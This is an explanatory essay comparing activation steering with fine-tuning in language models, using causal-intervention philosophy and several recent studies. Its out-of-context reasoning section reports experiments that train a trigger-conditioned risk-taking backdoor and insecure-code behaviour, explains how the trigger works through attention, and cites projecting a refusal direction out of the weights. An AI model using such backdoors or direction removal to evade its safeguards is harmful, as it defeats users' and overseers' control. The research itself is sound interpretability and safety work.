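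Adding a steering vector is one of the clearer interventions, because it resembles giving everyone the same sum of money. But fine-tuning changes a model's equations, and that alone may cause the same vector to produce different results before and after fine-tuning.

### When the whole can't change without its parts

Some variables consist of other variables, so we can't count every extra change against an intervention, as we have so far. A mimosa folds its leaves when someone touches it. The folding consists of cells at the base of the leaves releasing potassium ions, losing pressure, and collapsing. It would be odd to call touching the plant a fat-handed way to fold its leaves because it also affects those cells.

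Yet *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, by Baumgartner and Gebharter, shows that Woodward's original conditions have this result. The plant can't fold differently unless something changes in its cells, so whatever causes the folding also causes a change in the cells. Most philosophers in this debate hold that a whole doesn't cause its own parts to change. If so, the touch must affect the cells by a route that doesn't go through the folding, which the conditions forbid. The same reasoning applies to any whole, so no ideal intervention on a whole could be used to find out about its parts.

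This was a problem for the philosopher Carl Craver, who had proposed mutual manipulability as a test for the working parts of a mechanism. By this test, a part contributes to what the whole does if ideal interventions on the part change the whole and ideal interventions on the whole change the part. If ideal interventions on the whole can't exist, the test implies that no mechanism has working parts.

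*Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward, 2011) amended the conditions so that an intervention on X may reach Y by a route that bypasses X, provided the route runs through the variables that make up X. Researchers also no longer have to hold those variables fixed while they change X. *Soft control* (Friend, 2024) gives a further reason to modify the original theory: some of the interventions researchers need for testing causal claims affect variables off the path.

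Baumgartner and Gebharter object that the amendment permits too much. If interventions on the folding change the cells and interventions on the cells change the folding, Woodward's revised definition makes each a cause of the other. They suggest ruling this out by requiring an effect to change strictly later than its cause. Even with this requirement, a researcher can't know that a touch is an acceptable intervention on the folding without already knowing which changes in the cells make up the folding, which is what the experiment was supposed to reveal.

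Their solution is to treat fat-handedness as evidence. If every intervention on the whole also changes at least one of the suspected parts, and the whole and parts pass Craver's test, the best explanation is that the parts make up the whole. The inference is indirect, since somebody may still find an intervention that changes the whole without changing any of those parts. Eronen and Bringmann say the fat-handedness they discuss is independent of this kind, and the two should look different in experiments. Some treatment may well weaken a patient's belief without improving sleep, but no treatment can lower the total score on a depression questionnaire without changing at least one answer.

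The test is weak when the available tools are too similar. If every treatment for depression involved regular attention from another person, attention would appear to be part of recovery until somebody tried a treatment without it.

### Craver's reply and the dispute over it

In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich reply that mutual manipulability was a rule about evidence, which critics had mistaken for a theory of what parts are. They agree that wholes and parts can't cause each other. A nerve impulse can't cause its own rising phase, because it includes that phase. They describe what a mechanism does as a process that runs from an input to an output, and its parts as whatever lies causally between the two. For example, a roundworm backs away when someone touches its head. To study this, an experimenter only has to touch the worm, and doesn't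 need a special intervention on "backing away" as a whole.

Their revised test requires matching results from several experiments. Blocking a neuron while touching the worm should prevent or alter the retreat, and stimulating the neuron without a touch should produce it. An ordinary touch that makes the worm retreat should also activate the neuron. Finally, the activity that the experimenter blocks or produces must be the same kind of activity that follows an ordinary touch, and the ranges of the two must overlap. Oversized steering vectors, like those that Shih and colleagues measured, would probably not meet this last condition.

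Craver and colleagues present the test as sufficient but not necessary. A person with two healthy kidneys can lose one and still control the concentration of their blood, although both kidneys contribute to that control. The bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal spindle is part of how the bicycle works, but nobody can make the bicycle move by stimulating the bracket.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that the revision gives up what made the original proposal valuable. Finding what lies between an input and an output is ordinary causal discovery, so the relation between parts and wholes no longer plays a role. Touching the worm changes only the input. Changing the phenomenon itself would require changing how the worm responds to touch, for instance by rewiring its brain. They also find it unclear what "causally between" means.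 And because passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for being a part, failing it can't exclude anything. Craver once argued that increased blood flow is not part of how the brain performs a task, since people could still perform the task if the increase were prevented. Under the revised test, that result wouldn't rule out blood flow as a part. Baumgartner and Casini prefer the No De-Coupling theory, which builds on the idea that changes in a whole can't be separated from changes in its parts.

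The inability to show that something is not a part is the more serious objection for comparing steering with fine-tuning. The path check must be able to establish that an activation is *not* part of formality, since otherwise any side effect could count as a part. But the matching condition is useful whoever is right about the metaphysics, because it rules out evidence from states that the system never enters by itself.

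### Changing a part or changing something else

Whether a change is a side effect depends on which variable the researcher has chosen as the target. Poor sleep, for example, is one of the symptoms doctors use to diagnose depression. If depression is simply a pattern of symptoms, a treatment that improves sleep has changed part of the depression itself. If the target is the belief "I am a failure", better sleep is a separate change, and may be another way the treatment relieves depression. If depression is an underlying condition that causes the symptoms, sleep may have improved because the treatment improved that condition.

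Woodward's amendment allows an intervention to change a variable's parts, but different changes to the parts can have different effects. Eronen and Bringmann note that two people can both have major depression without sharing a single symptom. Two treatments could therefore lower the total score by the same amount, one by improving sleep and the other by reducing guilt, and have different effects on whether patients return to work, even if neither treatment affects work by any route other than the symptoms. The effect of lowering the total score is therefore ambiguous, as it was for total cholesterol.

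The engineer with the formal email model therefore has to decide which activations make up formality. Until she does, she can't tell whether the extra arithmetic mistakes in one copy call for a narrower edit or a better variable. She can start by looking for a third edit that makes the email equally formal without the extra mistakes, then check which activations it leaves unchanged.

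## One transformer layer: when an added vector equals a weight change

The engineer's two copies are easiest to compare inside a single layer, where she can write out what each edit adds to the activations and check by arithmetic whether the amounts are equal. In a few cases, they are equal for every input.

### A fixed vector is a change of bias

Most of a transformer's weights sit in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W and may add a constant bias b. Adding a steering vector v to the layer's output gives

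(Wx + b) + v = Wx + (b + v)

so steering with v and changing the bias from b to b + v are the same edit, with identical off-target outcomes.

The identity holds only if the engineer adds v at every token position, because a bias acts at all of them. A vector added only at the last token of the prompt has no equivalent bias. The layer also needs a bias to change, and many current models leave biases out of most layers. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that the weight matrices cannot absorb a constant offset. The engineer would have to add a bias to such a model as a new parameter.

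She could get round this if some part of the layer's input never changed. Suppose u is a direction along which every input has the same component c. Then the weight change ΔW = vuᵀ/c adds exactly v for every input. If the component varies by 10% between inputs, so does the length of the added vector. Some trained LoRA changes behave almost like a constant added vector.

### Removing or scaling a direction

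A different identity covers edits that remove a feature. Let d be a vector of length one that stands for formal tone. Removing the tone component from an activation h means computing

h′ = h − d(dᵀh)

where dᵀh is the size of h's component along d. If h is (3, 4) and d is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0).

The residual stream is a sum of contributions, each of the form Wz, where z is the input to a layer that writes to the stream. Removing d from one contribution gives

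Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

so the engineer can get the same result by replacing W with W − ddᵀW. She has to do this for every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that turns tokens into vectors at the start, or the others will go on writing along d. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives the general result, that removing a direction from the activations throughout a network equals projecting it out of all these matrices.

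Unlike ordinary steering, this edit replaces the tone component's value instead of shifting it, setting it to zero whatever the prompt.

The engineer can also strengthen the direction by replacing W with W + a·ddᵀW, which multiplies the layer's output along d by 1 + a. With a = 0.5, a prompt that produced a tone component of 4 now produces 6, and one that produced 0 still produces 0. Adding the fixed vector 2d also raises 4 to 6, but it raises 0 to 2. As Glass and colleagues note, scaling cannot induce a feature that isn't already present.

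Glass and colleagues built a scaling edit for brief replies into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned all the weights on general instruction data. In one of them, SOLAR-10.7B, the edit cut the average reply to prompts asking for a short answer from 126.5 tokens to 72.1, and fine-tuning brought it back to 128.2. In the brevity runs, fine-tuning restored at most 0.1% of the strength that the edit had changed along d, so it must have made SOLAR's replies longer in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. The three Llama models in the study kept their short replies after the same training.

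This applies the path check to a change that has been undone. Someone who looked only at reply length would conclude that fine-tuning had restored the brevity variable to its old value, while someone who looked only at the weights would conclude that the model was still brief.

### Equal on emails, unequal on programs

Most weight changes are neither a constant nor a projection. Take a layer whose input has two components. The input is (1, 0) when the user asks for an email and (0, 1) when the user asks for a computer program, and the second component of the output stands for formality. Training makes the smallest possible LoRA change, with thin matrices one column wide:

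ΔW = (0, 2)ᵀ(1, 0)

This adds (0, 2) for each unit of the input's first component and ignores the second component. The steering vector is (0, 2).

| Request | Input | Weight change adds | Steering adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| email | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| program | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |

If the engineer tests her copies only on emails, she will find no difference. When asked for a program, the steered copy may write the program's comments in the style of a solicitor, while the trained copy writes them as before. The edits fail the value check, and no other fixed vector would pass it. If both requests are equally common, the vector with the smallest average squared error is (0, 1), which is too weak for emails and too strong for programs.

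Kunda and colleagues prove that the average squared error of the best single vector is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs and Q measures how fast the amount added by the weight change can vary with the input. In the example, L is √2 and Q is 2, so the limit is 4, while the actual error is 1. A second error arises because they assume that the effect of a weight change is proportional to its strength, which is usually not true in a deep network.

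Kunda and colleagues also measured the loss in real models. They trained LoRA changes for three styles (laboured analogies, bullet points and archaic language) and converted them into one vector per layer. They then applied the styles alone and in combination, and counted how often each one appeared in the output.

| Model | Edit | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
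| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LoRA | 82.8% | 98.5% | 87.0% |
| | vectors | 69.8% | 89.2% | 70.2% |
| Mistral-7B | LoRA | 77.5% | 91.2% | 61.3% |
| | vectors | 0.3% | 64.1% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | LoRA | 62.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| | vectors | 0.3% | 55.9% | 45.0% |

On Gemma, the vectors kept most of the archaic language but lost the analogies completely. They did produce analogies on Qwen, so the style alone can't explain the failure on Gemma, even though an analogy has to suit its subject and the added vector is constant. The results also don't separate the error caused by averaging over prompts from the error that appears at full strength.

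### Equal formality, unequal length

Two different edits can also pass the value check. Suppose an activation has components p and q, both 0 before any edit, and formality is their sum. One later layer uses the sum to choose the wording, and another uses the difference to set the length of the reply to 100 + 20(p − q) words.

| Edit | Adds | Formality | Reply length |
|---|---|---|---|
| steering | (2, 0) | 2 | 140 words |
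| fine-tuning | (0, 2) | 2 | 60 words |
| a third edit | (1, 1) | 2 | 100 words |

Here p and q correspond to the two kinds of cholesterol. Even a perfect detector of formality would give the same reading for all three edits, and so would readers who judged only the wording. The 2 determines the effect on wording, but the effect on length depends on how the edit produced the 2.

The third edit leaves the length at its original value, so the engineer might call it clean and the other two fat-handed. But that assumes the sum and the difference are the real variables. If the real variables are p and q, the third edit is another mixture. As with Spirtes's two particles, the numbers are consistent with either choice of variables.

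Ordinary prompts can help show which edits match the model's normal behavior. If every naturally formal request raises p and q together, the third edit reproduces what the model does by itself, and the other two put it in states it doesn't normally enter. If some formal requests raise p and others raise q, the model already has two ways of being formal, which a single number for formality doesn't distinguish.

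In practice, two kinds of edit can produce the intended result at broadly similar rates while adding vectors that point in very different directions. Shih and colleagues found a median cosine similarity of 0.254 between the vectors added by two such kinds of edit.

### Steering before and after the MLP

So far the layers have been linear. Each block of a transformer also contains a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token position separately and is not linear. In most current models it is gated. It takes an activation h and computes

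m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h), then outputs W_d m

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and φ is a nonlinear function. The entries of φ(W_g h) act as gates that control how much of each entry of W_u h gets through. The matrix W_d then writes the result to the residual stream.

Adila and colleagues compare two small edits to this MLP. One adds a vector Δh to the activation before it enters. The other changes the three matrices by ΔW_g, ΔW_u and ΔW_d. Write a for W_g h and u for W_u h, let φ′ be the slope of φ, and ignore squares and products of small quantities. Steering then changes the output by

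W_d[(φ′(a) ⊙ u) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(a) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

and fine-tuning changes it by

W_d[(φ′(a) ⊙ u) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(a) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)] + (ΔW_d)m

The parts in square brackets have the same form. Steering reproduces the fine-tuned bracket if a single vector Δh makes W_g Δh close to ΔW_g h and W_u Δh close to ΔW_u h. The last term, (ΔW_d)m, has no counterpart in the steering formula because steering before the MLP leaves W_d unchanged.

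For example, suppose m is a single number and W_d writes it to the stream as (m, 0). Training then changes W_d so that it writes (m, 0.5m). With the original W_d, a vector added before the MLP can change m, but the second component stays at 0. Adila and Cooper give the general condition in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*: steering can match the extra term from training only if it can produce that term through the original W_d for every token.

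The condition is less strict in a full-sized model than in the tiny one. In real MLPs, m has several times as many entries as the output, so W_d can usually produce outputs in every direction. A fixed vector can't change from token to token, but a vector chosen separately for each token might then match the missing term. It might have to be so large, though, that the first-order formula no longer applied.

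Steering after the MLP avoids the problem because an edit that varies with the input can add (ΔW_d)m directly. The edit can act on the MLP's output alone or on the whole block's output, after the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream. A fixed vector has the same effect in both places because the order of addition doesn't matter, but if the edit is computed from the activation, the place determines what information it can use. In a Llama model that Adila and colleagues examined, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the block's output, and an edit computed from the MLP's output alone doesn't use the remainder.

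They therefore steered after every block with

h → h + W₂W₁h

where W₁ and W₂ are thin matrices that they trained on the task. Across six benchmarks, average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with about 0.04% as many trained parameters. But the amount added depends on h, as it does in LoRA, so the edit is closer to inserting an extra weight matrix than to adding a steering vector. When they trained one fixed vector per block instead, the average gap grew to between 1.7 and 4.7 points. The size of the loss depended heavily on the task. On a benchmark of nested list operations, a Qwen model scored 77.1% with full fine-tuning, 74.0% with the matrices and 65.3% with the vectors. On a test of resolving pronouns, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 86.4% with full fine-tuning and 86.6% with the vectors.

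Matching a fine-tuned model's accuracy doesn't establish that an edit reproduces its activations. Adila and Cooper also computed the exact difference between the fine-tuned and original activations on each input. Adding this difference to the original activations reproduces the fine-tuned model by construction. When they replaced the difference with the best linear function of the activation, the output probabilities were about as far from the fine-tuned model's as those of an earlier steering method, or further. Linear edits that they trained directly on the tasks still did well, probably by reaching the right answers without recreating the fine-tuned activations. Adila and colleagues report mainly accuracy and say they did not study broader side effects comprehensively, so the effects check remains open.

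### What the skip connection rules out

A skip connection adds a block's input to the MLP's output, which limits what each method can do in a single layer. The block's output is x + WF(x), where x is the input, W is the MLP's last matrix, and F(x) is everything the MLP computes before W. Fine-tuning W changes WF(x) but not x. Linear steering after the block multiplies the whole sum by one matrix, so x and WF(x) change together.

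Adila and colleagues illustrate this with F(x) = ReLU(x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The strengths below are chosen so that every edit doubles the output at x = 1.

| Edit | Output | At x = 1 | At x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | x + ReLU(x) | 2 | −1 |
| fine-tuning W | x + 3·ReLU(x) | 4 | −1 |
| linear steering | 2(x + ReLU(x)) | 4 | −2 |
| fixed vector | x + ReLU(x) + 2 | 4 | 1 |

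A researcher who tested only x = 1 could not tell the three edits apart. At x = −1 they give different results, and one of them changes the sign.

Neither fine-tuning W nor linear steering alone can produce every combination of x and ReLU(x). For example, producing 2x + 5·ReLU(x) requires training W to give x + 2.5·ReLU(x), then steering to double the sum. Adila and colleagues prove that the two methods together can produce almost any such combination. Their proof holds F fixed, but a real training run can also change the weights inside F and in other layers. The limits on each method therefore apply at one place in the network, and changes elsewhere in the model may be able to compensate for those limits.

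Adila and colleagues then trained a LoRA change and a steering edit together on the same task. The two produced shifts in similar directions. According to their analysis, this happens because early in training each edit grows in whatever directions reduce the model's current errors, and the errors are the same for both. The similarity therefore need not mean that both found the same feature. When the researchers forced the two edits to write in perpendicular directions, the combination often did better than either alone, so two edits can evidently help with the same task while having almost no direction in common. On school mathematics problems, a Gemma model scored 24.4% with both edits, 22.6% with LoRA alone and 21.6% with steering alone.

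### One formula and two measures

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, argue for a closer relationship. They write all the edits as cases of one formula for a linear layer:

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Steering changes only the bias, which adds m₂Δb to the layer's output, while LoRA changes only the matrix, which adds m₁ΔWh. Fine-tuning the layer can change both. The multipliers m₁ and m₂ scale these changes, so researchers can strengthen or weaken a trained weight change just as they would a steering vector.

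The formula is correct and makes edits easier to compare, but it doesn't show that they are equal. It covers both edits in the example of emails and programs, even though those edits agree on only one of the two inputs. Xu and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from varying how much of each edit they apply.

For each prompt they prepared two complete answers that differ in the target property, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. Let P₊ be the probability that the model gives to the answer with the property and P₋ the probability of the one without it. They define

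preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference measures which way the model leans, and utility is supposed to measure whether it can still do the task. If P₊ is 0.3 and P₋ is 0.1, preference is 1.10 and utility is −0.41. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.09 and 0.01, preference doubles to 2.20 but utility falls to −2.20, because the model now puts 90% of its probability on other text.

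The split assumes that a model's tendency towards the property is independent of its ability to do the task. It also treats everything except the two prepared answers as failure. A good review in different words lowers utility just as nonsense does, so a fall in utility may partly reflect a change of wording.

Xu and colleagues ran the test on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 and Qwen-2.5-7B at layer 14. They used a personality questionnaire, open-ended questions about seeking power, and ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench. The weight changes and LoRA acted on the last matrix of the MLP, and the vectors acted on the residual stream.

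The curves had similar shapes for every kind of edit. Preference rose roughly linearly at small doses, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near a dose of zero, fell as the dose grew in either direction, and then levelled off. So increasing the strength of either fine-tuning or steering past a certain point damages the text.

### Activations outside the normal range

Xu and colleagues explain the curves by hypothesizing that, on ordinary inputs, a layer's activations stay in or near the activation manifold, a small region of the space of possible vectors. The later layers learned to process vectors from that region. A small edit moves the activation along the target direction without taking it far outside the region, so preference rises in proportion to the size of the edit. A large edit moves it well outside, where the later layers process it less reliably, and both the added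 preference and the model's general competence decay.

They express this as

preference = (αm + β)·D(m) + constant

where m is the dose, α measures how well the edit lines up with the preference direction, β is the starting point, and D(m) falls towards 0 as the activation leaves the normal region. The formula for utility has the decay D(m) but no αm term.

The natural region can be curved. Some models, for example, represent the days of the week around a circle. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the circle, where no day lies, while a path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares moving an activation in a straight line, as ordinary steering does, with moving it along the curve. The oversized vectors that Shih and colleagues measured are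 also consistent with the idea that steering can push activations outside their normal range.

The direct evidence from Xu and colleagues is weaker than their fits suggest. Their formulas account for more than 95% of the variation in most of the curves, though only 70% on test prompts for one LoRA edit. But the formula for each preference curve has nine adjustable numbers: three in D(m) for positive doses, three for negative doses, and α, β and the constant. That is enough to fit many smooth curves that rise and flatten. They also used the decline in performance to infer the distance from the normal region. Measuring that distance independently would test the explanation much better.

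### Whether matching curves show one variable

We can use the example with p and q to test what the curves can show. Suppose steering adds (m, 0), fine-tuning adds (0, m), and m increases from 0. Formality equals m for both edits at every dose, so if the model's choice between a formal and a casual answer depends only on formality, the two preference curves are identical. Both edits are also the same size at every dose, so if competence declines with the size of the edit, the utility curves are identical too. But reply length is 100 + 20m for one edit and 100 − 20m for the other.

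Two edits can therefore produce perfectly matching curves and still do different things. Ostermann and colleagues count steering as a causal intervention on a specific variable partly because its downstream effects are predictable. Both edits here have completely predictable effects on formality, but both also change other things.

The real curves match less closely than those in the example. They have similar shapes, but the dose has no common unit, since m = 1 is whatever size of edit the training or averaging produced. We would also expect similar shapes from very different edits, because almost any small change to a smooth function has a roughly proportional effect, and almost any very large change to a network's activations will damage its output.

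The edits also differed in how well they worked. On the AxBench concepts, an AI judge scored Gemma's text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the target concept. A vector computed from average differences scored 1.16, a trained vector 1.70 and a LoRA change with the same training objective 1.76. The similar scores of the trained vector and the LoRA change make it more plausible that they do something similar, but the score measures only the concept that both were trained to produce.

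Xu and colleagues' preference measure could support a much harder test. The engineer would first set her two edits to doses that give the same preference for formal over casual answers on each prompt. She would then apply the measure to pairs of answers that differ in something else, such as length or whether a sum is correct. In the example, the pair that differs in length would be enough to show that the edits differ. If her two copies agreed across a wide range of such pairs, on prompts unlike the ones she trained on, that would be hard to explain unless both edits had changed much the same thing.

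## Fine-tuning that a single added vector can replace

Some LoRA changes, such as the one for analogies in Gemma, stop working when fixed vectors replace them, but others keep almost all of their effect. The best-studied examples of the second kind are in models that infer a fact or trait that their training data never states, and in models that improve at mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of supplying example answers to copy.

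### Guessing the city behind a code name

Suppose a model trains on thousands of statements giving the distance and direction from "City 12345" to other cities, but is never told which city this is. When asked afterwards to name the city, it answers "Tokyo", and it can also answer other questions about Tokyo. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the model relies on facts that are scattered across its training data and don't appear in the prompt.

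Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied four tasks of this kind on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google:

- **Locations:** the city task just described.
- **Functions:** the model learns to predict the output of a Python function with a meaningless name, and the test asks it to describe the function in words or code.
- **Risky or safe behaviour:** the model learns always to choose the risky option, or always the safe one, without labels. The test asks whether it is a risk-taker.
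- **Risk backdoor:** the model learns to take risks only when the prompt contains a trigger, and the test asks whether it has such a trigger.

They used rank-64 LoRA, applied either to the MLPs of every layer or to the last matrix of a single MLP. Training one layer was often enough. On Functions and Locations it worked better than training all of them, which almost never produced a model that passed the test, probably because it overfitted the training examples. With the same data, whether a model could describe the function depended only on which weights were trained, so whether steering matches fine-tuning on these tasks also depends on that choice.

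### What the adapter adds to each token

*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes LoRA as a form of conditional steering. The trained change, or adapter, adds a sum of terms

v₁(c₁ᵀh) + v₂(c₂ᵀh) + ...

to the layer's output. Each term adds a direction vᵢ with a strength that depends on how well the activation h lines up with another direction cᵢ. An adapter 64 columns wide has 64 such terms.

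To see how many directions their one-layer adapters used, Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors each adapter added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage on naval history. They then compared all 780 pairs of these 40 vectors. On the three tasks they plotted, which exclude the backdoor, the absolute cosine similarity of a pair was almost always close to 1. Although these adapters could have written in many directions, each one almost always wrote in nearly the same direction or its opposite, on both texts.

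However, an absolute cosine ignores length and sign. Adding (0, 2) at one token and (0, −0.1) at another gives a perfect score, although the second vector is much shorter and points the opposite way. The measurement shows that an adapter uses a single direction, but not whether it does so at a constant strength.

The researchers tested this by replacing the adapter with a fixed vector. They extracted the main direction from the adapter's outputs, scaled it to the adapter's average strength along that direction, and added it to the original model. On Functions, the extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well. The adapter evidently benefited from something beyond the average vector, perhaps the variation in strength.

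Multiplying a vector by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores shows which tokens the vector promotes most directly. For some of these vectors, the tokens are clearly related to the training. For the model trained on safe choices, the top ten tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, but also "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo promoted "URI" and "engender", which have no obvious connection with Japan.

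### Vectors trained from scratch

Wang and colleagues also trained vectors on the same data without an adapter. These vectors matched or outperformed LoRA on the tests, except on the backdoor task.

The intervention was less constant than adding a single vector suggests. For Functions and Locations, the researchers added the vectors only at the tokens of the code name, and for the risk tasks only at the last token before the answer. They therefore chose where the vector applied, which an adapter has to learn from its input. They also added the vector before Gemma normalises the MLP's output and adds it to the residual stream, so the amount that reached the stream could still vary with the text.

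They hypothesize that the original model already represents the concept, such as risk-taking or a particular city, and uses this representation in many later computations. On this account, LoRA and vector training both push activations towards that representation, which would explain why the new behaviour spreads so far beyond the training task. If this is right, both edits set the same variable.

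Training doesn't find one obvious candidate for the vector. If "City 12345" stands for London, that candidate is the model's average activation on "London" across many sentences minus its activation on the code name. Adding this difference works well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it. On Functions, five training runs that differed only in random seed also produced vectors quite unlike each other.

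So several different vectors give the right answers. They may all lead to the same internal state a few layers later, in which case the hypothesis holds, or they may produce the answers through different states. Cosine similarity at the point of the edit can't distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't compare the states that later layers compute.

### A constant vector with a conditional effect

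In the backdoor task, the model has to take risks when the trigger is present and play safe otherwise. With the trained vector added, it did this correctly on almost all new examples of the trained behaviour. This is surprising because the vector added to the last token is the same whether or not the trigger is present.

Attention probably explains it. An attention layer computes a query at the current token and a key at each earlier token, and copies most information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, one of them the trigger, and all ten match equally well, with a score of 0. Each gets 10% of the attention. A steering vector that raises only the trigger's score to 4 increases its share to

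e⁴ / (e⁴ + 9) ≈ 86%

If the information copied from the trigger favours risk, the model takes risks. Without the trigger, the vector has nothing to match and changes very little. Wang and colleagues found that the trigger stopped working when they restored the last token's original queries in every layer, which they call preliminary evidence for this explanation.

This complicates the value check. If formality is measured at the layer where the vector is added, a constant shift cannot match a training run that made the model twice as responsive to formal requests. But a few layers later, the vector's effect can depend on the prompt, so fine-tuning and steering might match there.

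Neither LoRA nor the vector made the model report its backdoor. Both scored below the unmodified model on that test, so the task shows only that they match on the behaviour they were trained to produce.

### Models that describe their own habits

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single vector can also make a model appear to know something about itself, as when a model that has learned to take risks calls itself a risk-taker. They trained models to make risky economic choices, write insecure code, or play a game in which the model must get somebody to say a secret word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it first. Then they asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and recorded the proportion of answers that counted as self-aware.

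| Edit | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 32 columns, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| LoRA, one column, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| vector extracted from LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

An adapter with one column can only write along one direction, so replacing it with a vector mainly tests whether its strength needs to vary with the input. This makes the close match between the one-column adapter and the vectors less surprising. Varying the strength may matter a little for insecure code, since the extracted vector lost nine points there, though a trained vector more than made up the loss.

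The perfect scores for risky choices aren't very informative either. An edit that makes a model slightly reckless and one that makes it extremely reckless could both score 1.00 on a question with a one-word answer.

It is also doubtful that the variable is self-awareness. One of the questions is "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A vector that pushes everything the model writes towards risk would produce the answer "risk" whether or not the model had any access to its own habits. An easy test would be to ask the steered model about someone else, such as a cautious accountant. If it says the accountant prefers risk too, the vector has changed how it talks about risk in general.

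Bozoukov and colleagues trained vectors for the risk and code tasks on the same Qwen model, and the vectors for the two tasks had cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. Using a vector from one domain in the other produced self-aware answers only 10% to 22% of the time. They conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain. A simpler reading is that training changed two unrelated variables, risk preference and code quality, and the model can answer questions about either.

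### What replacing the adapter establishes

If an adapter adds exactly the same vector at every token, steering with that vector makes the same edit and has the same side effects, whatever the vector represents.

The experiments support only the weaker claim that a vector scores about the same as the adapter. The three checks are still necessary, and the out-of-context cases only partly pass them.

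On values, the edits agree on average accuracy. Nobody measured the supposed feature separately, on each prompt, in both the fine-tuned and steered models.

This work is strongest on the effects check. A model trained to choose between gambles was never trained to describe itself, yet the steered and fine-tuned models do so about equally well. But every test question concerns the trained concept. A model that treats "City 12345" as Tokyo might also give shorter answers or make more spelling mistakes, and these tests would not detect it. On Functions and Locations, the all-layer adapter fails even these tests, so it doesn't match the vector.

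Neither group tested whether the adapter produces the behaviour through the vector's direction, which would require removing that direction from what the adapter adds and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. Bozoukov and colleagues did remove the code directions from the risk vectors, and at least 92% of answers remained self-aware, but this tests whether the code and risk domains are separate.

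Glass and colleagues studied models with built-in steering edits. Further training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random ones, but the changes were nearly perpendicular to those that would have undone the edit. So finding that fine-tuning changes weights along the steering direction wouldn't be enough to show that it acts on the same variable as steering.

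Even if a future experiment passed all three checks, researchers would still need separate evidence to call the shared variable "risk preference", because the vector and the adapter could both be changing something else. For example, both might increase the model's preference for large numbers, which could make it choose the biggest prize. The two edits would still match.

### Reinforcement learning with one vector per layer

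In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model writes several solutions to a problem and receives a reward for each correct final answer. Training makes the rewarded solutions more likely, usually by changing all the model's weights. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze the weights and trained only one steering vector per layer. Sinii and colleagues report in the published version that this adds about 0.0016% more parameters to a model with 8 billion parameters.

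*Think small*, a poster by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, reports that for most models, average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks was very close to that of full training.

| Model | Before training | Vectors | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% |
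| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

Vectors did worse in an earlier set of experiments, which also included LoRA. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, vectors scored 5.1 to 6.6 points below full training in three of four models, while LoRA with four columns scored 1.1 to 2.4 points below. Sinii and colleagues take this to mean that a fixed vector lacks the finer, input-dependent control that LoRA has. In the fourth model, though, vectors matched full training at 87.2% and LoRA scored 1.8 points lower.

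Vectors sometimes scored higher than full training. On the harder MATH benchmark, the smallest Qwen model reached 51.4% with vectors and 44.5% with full training. Full training can do anything that a set of vectors can do, at least approximately, so this training run can't have been close to the best possible. Saying that vectors are "as good as full training" here therefore only compares them with one training recipe.

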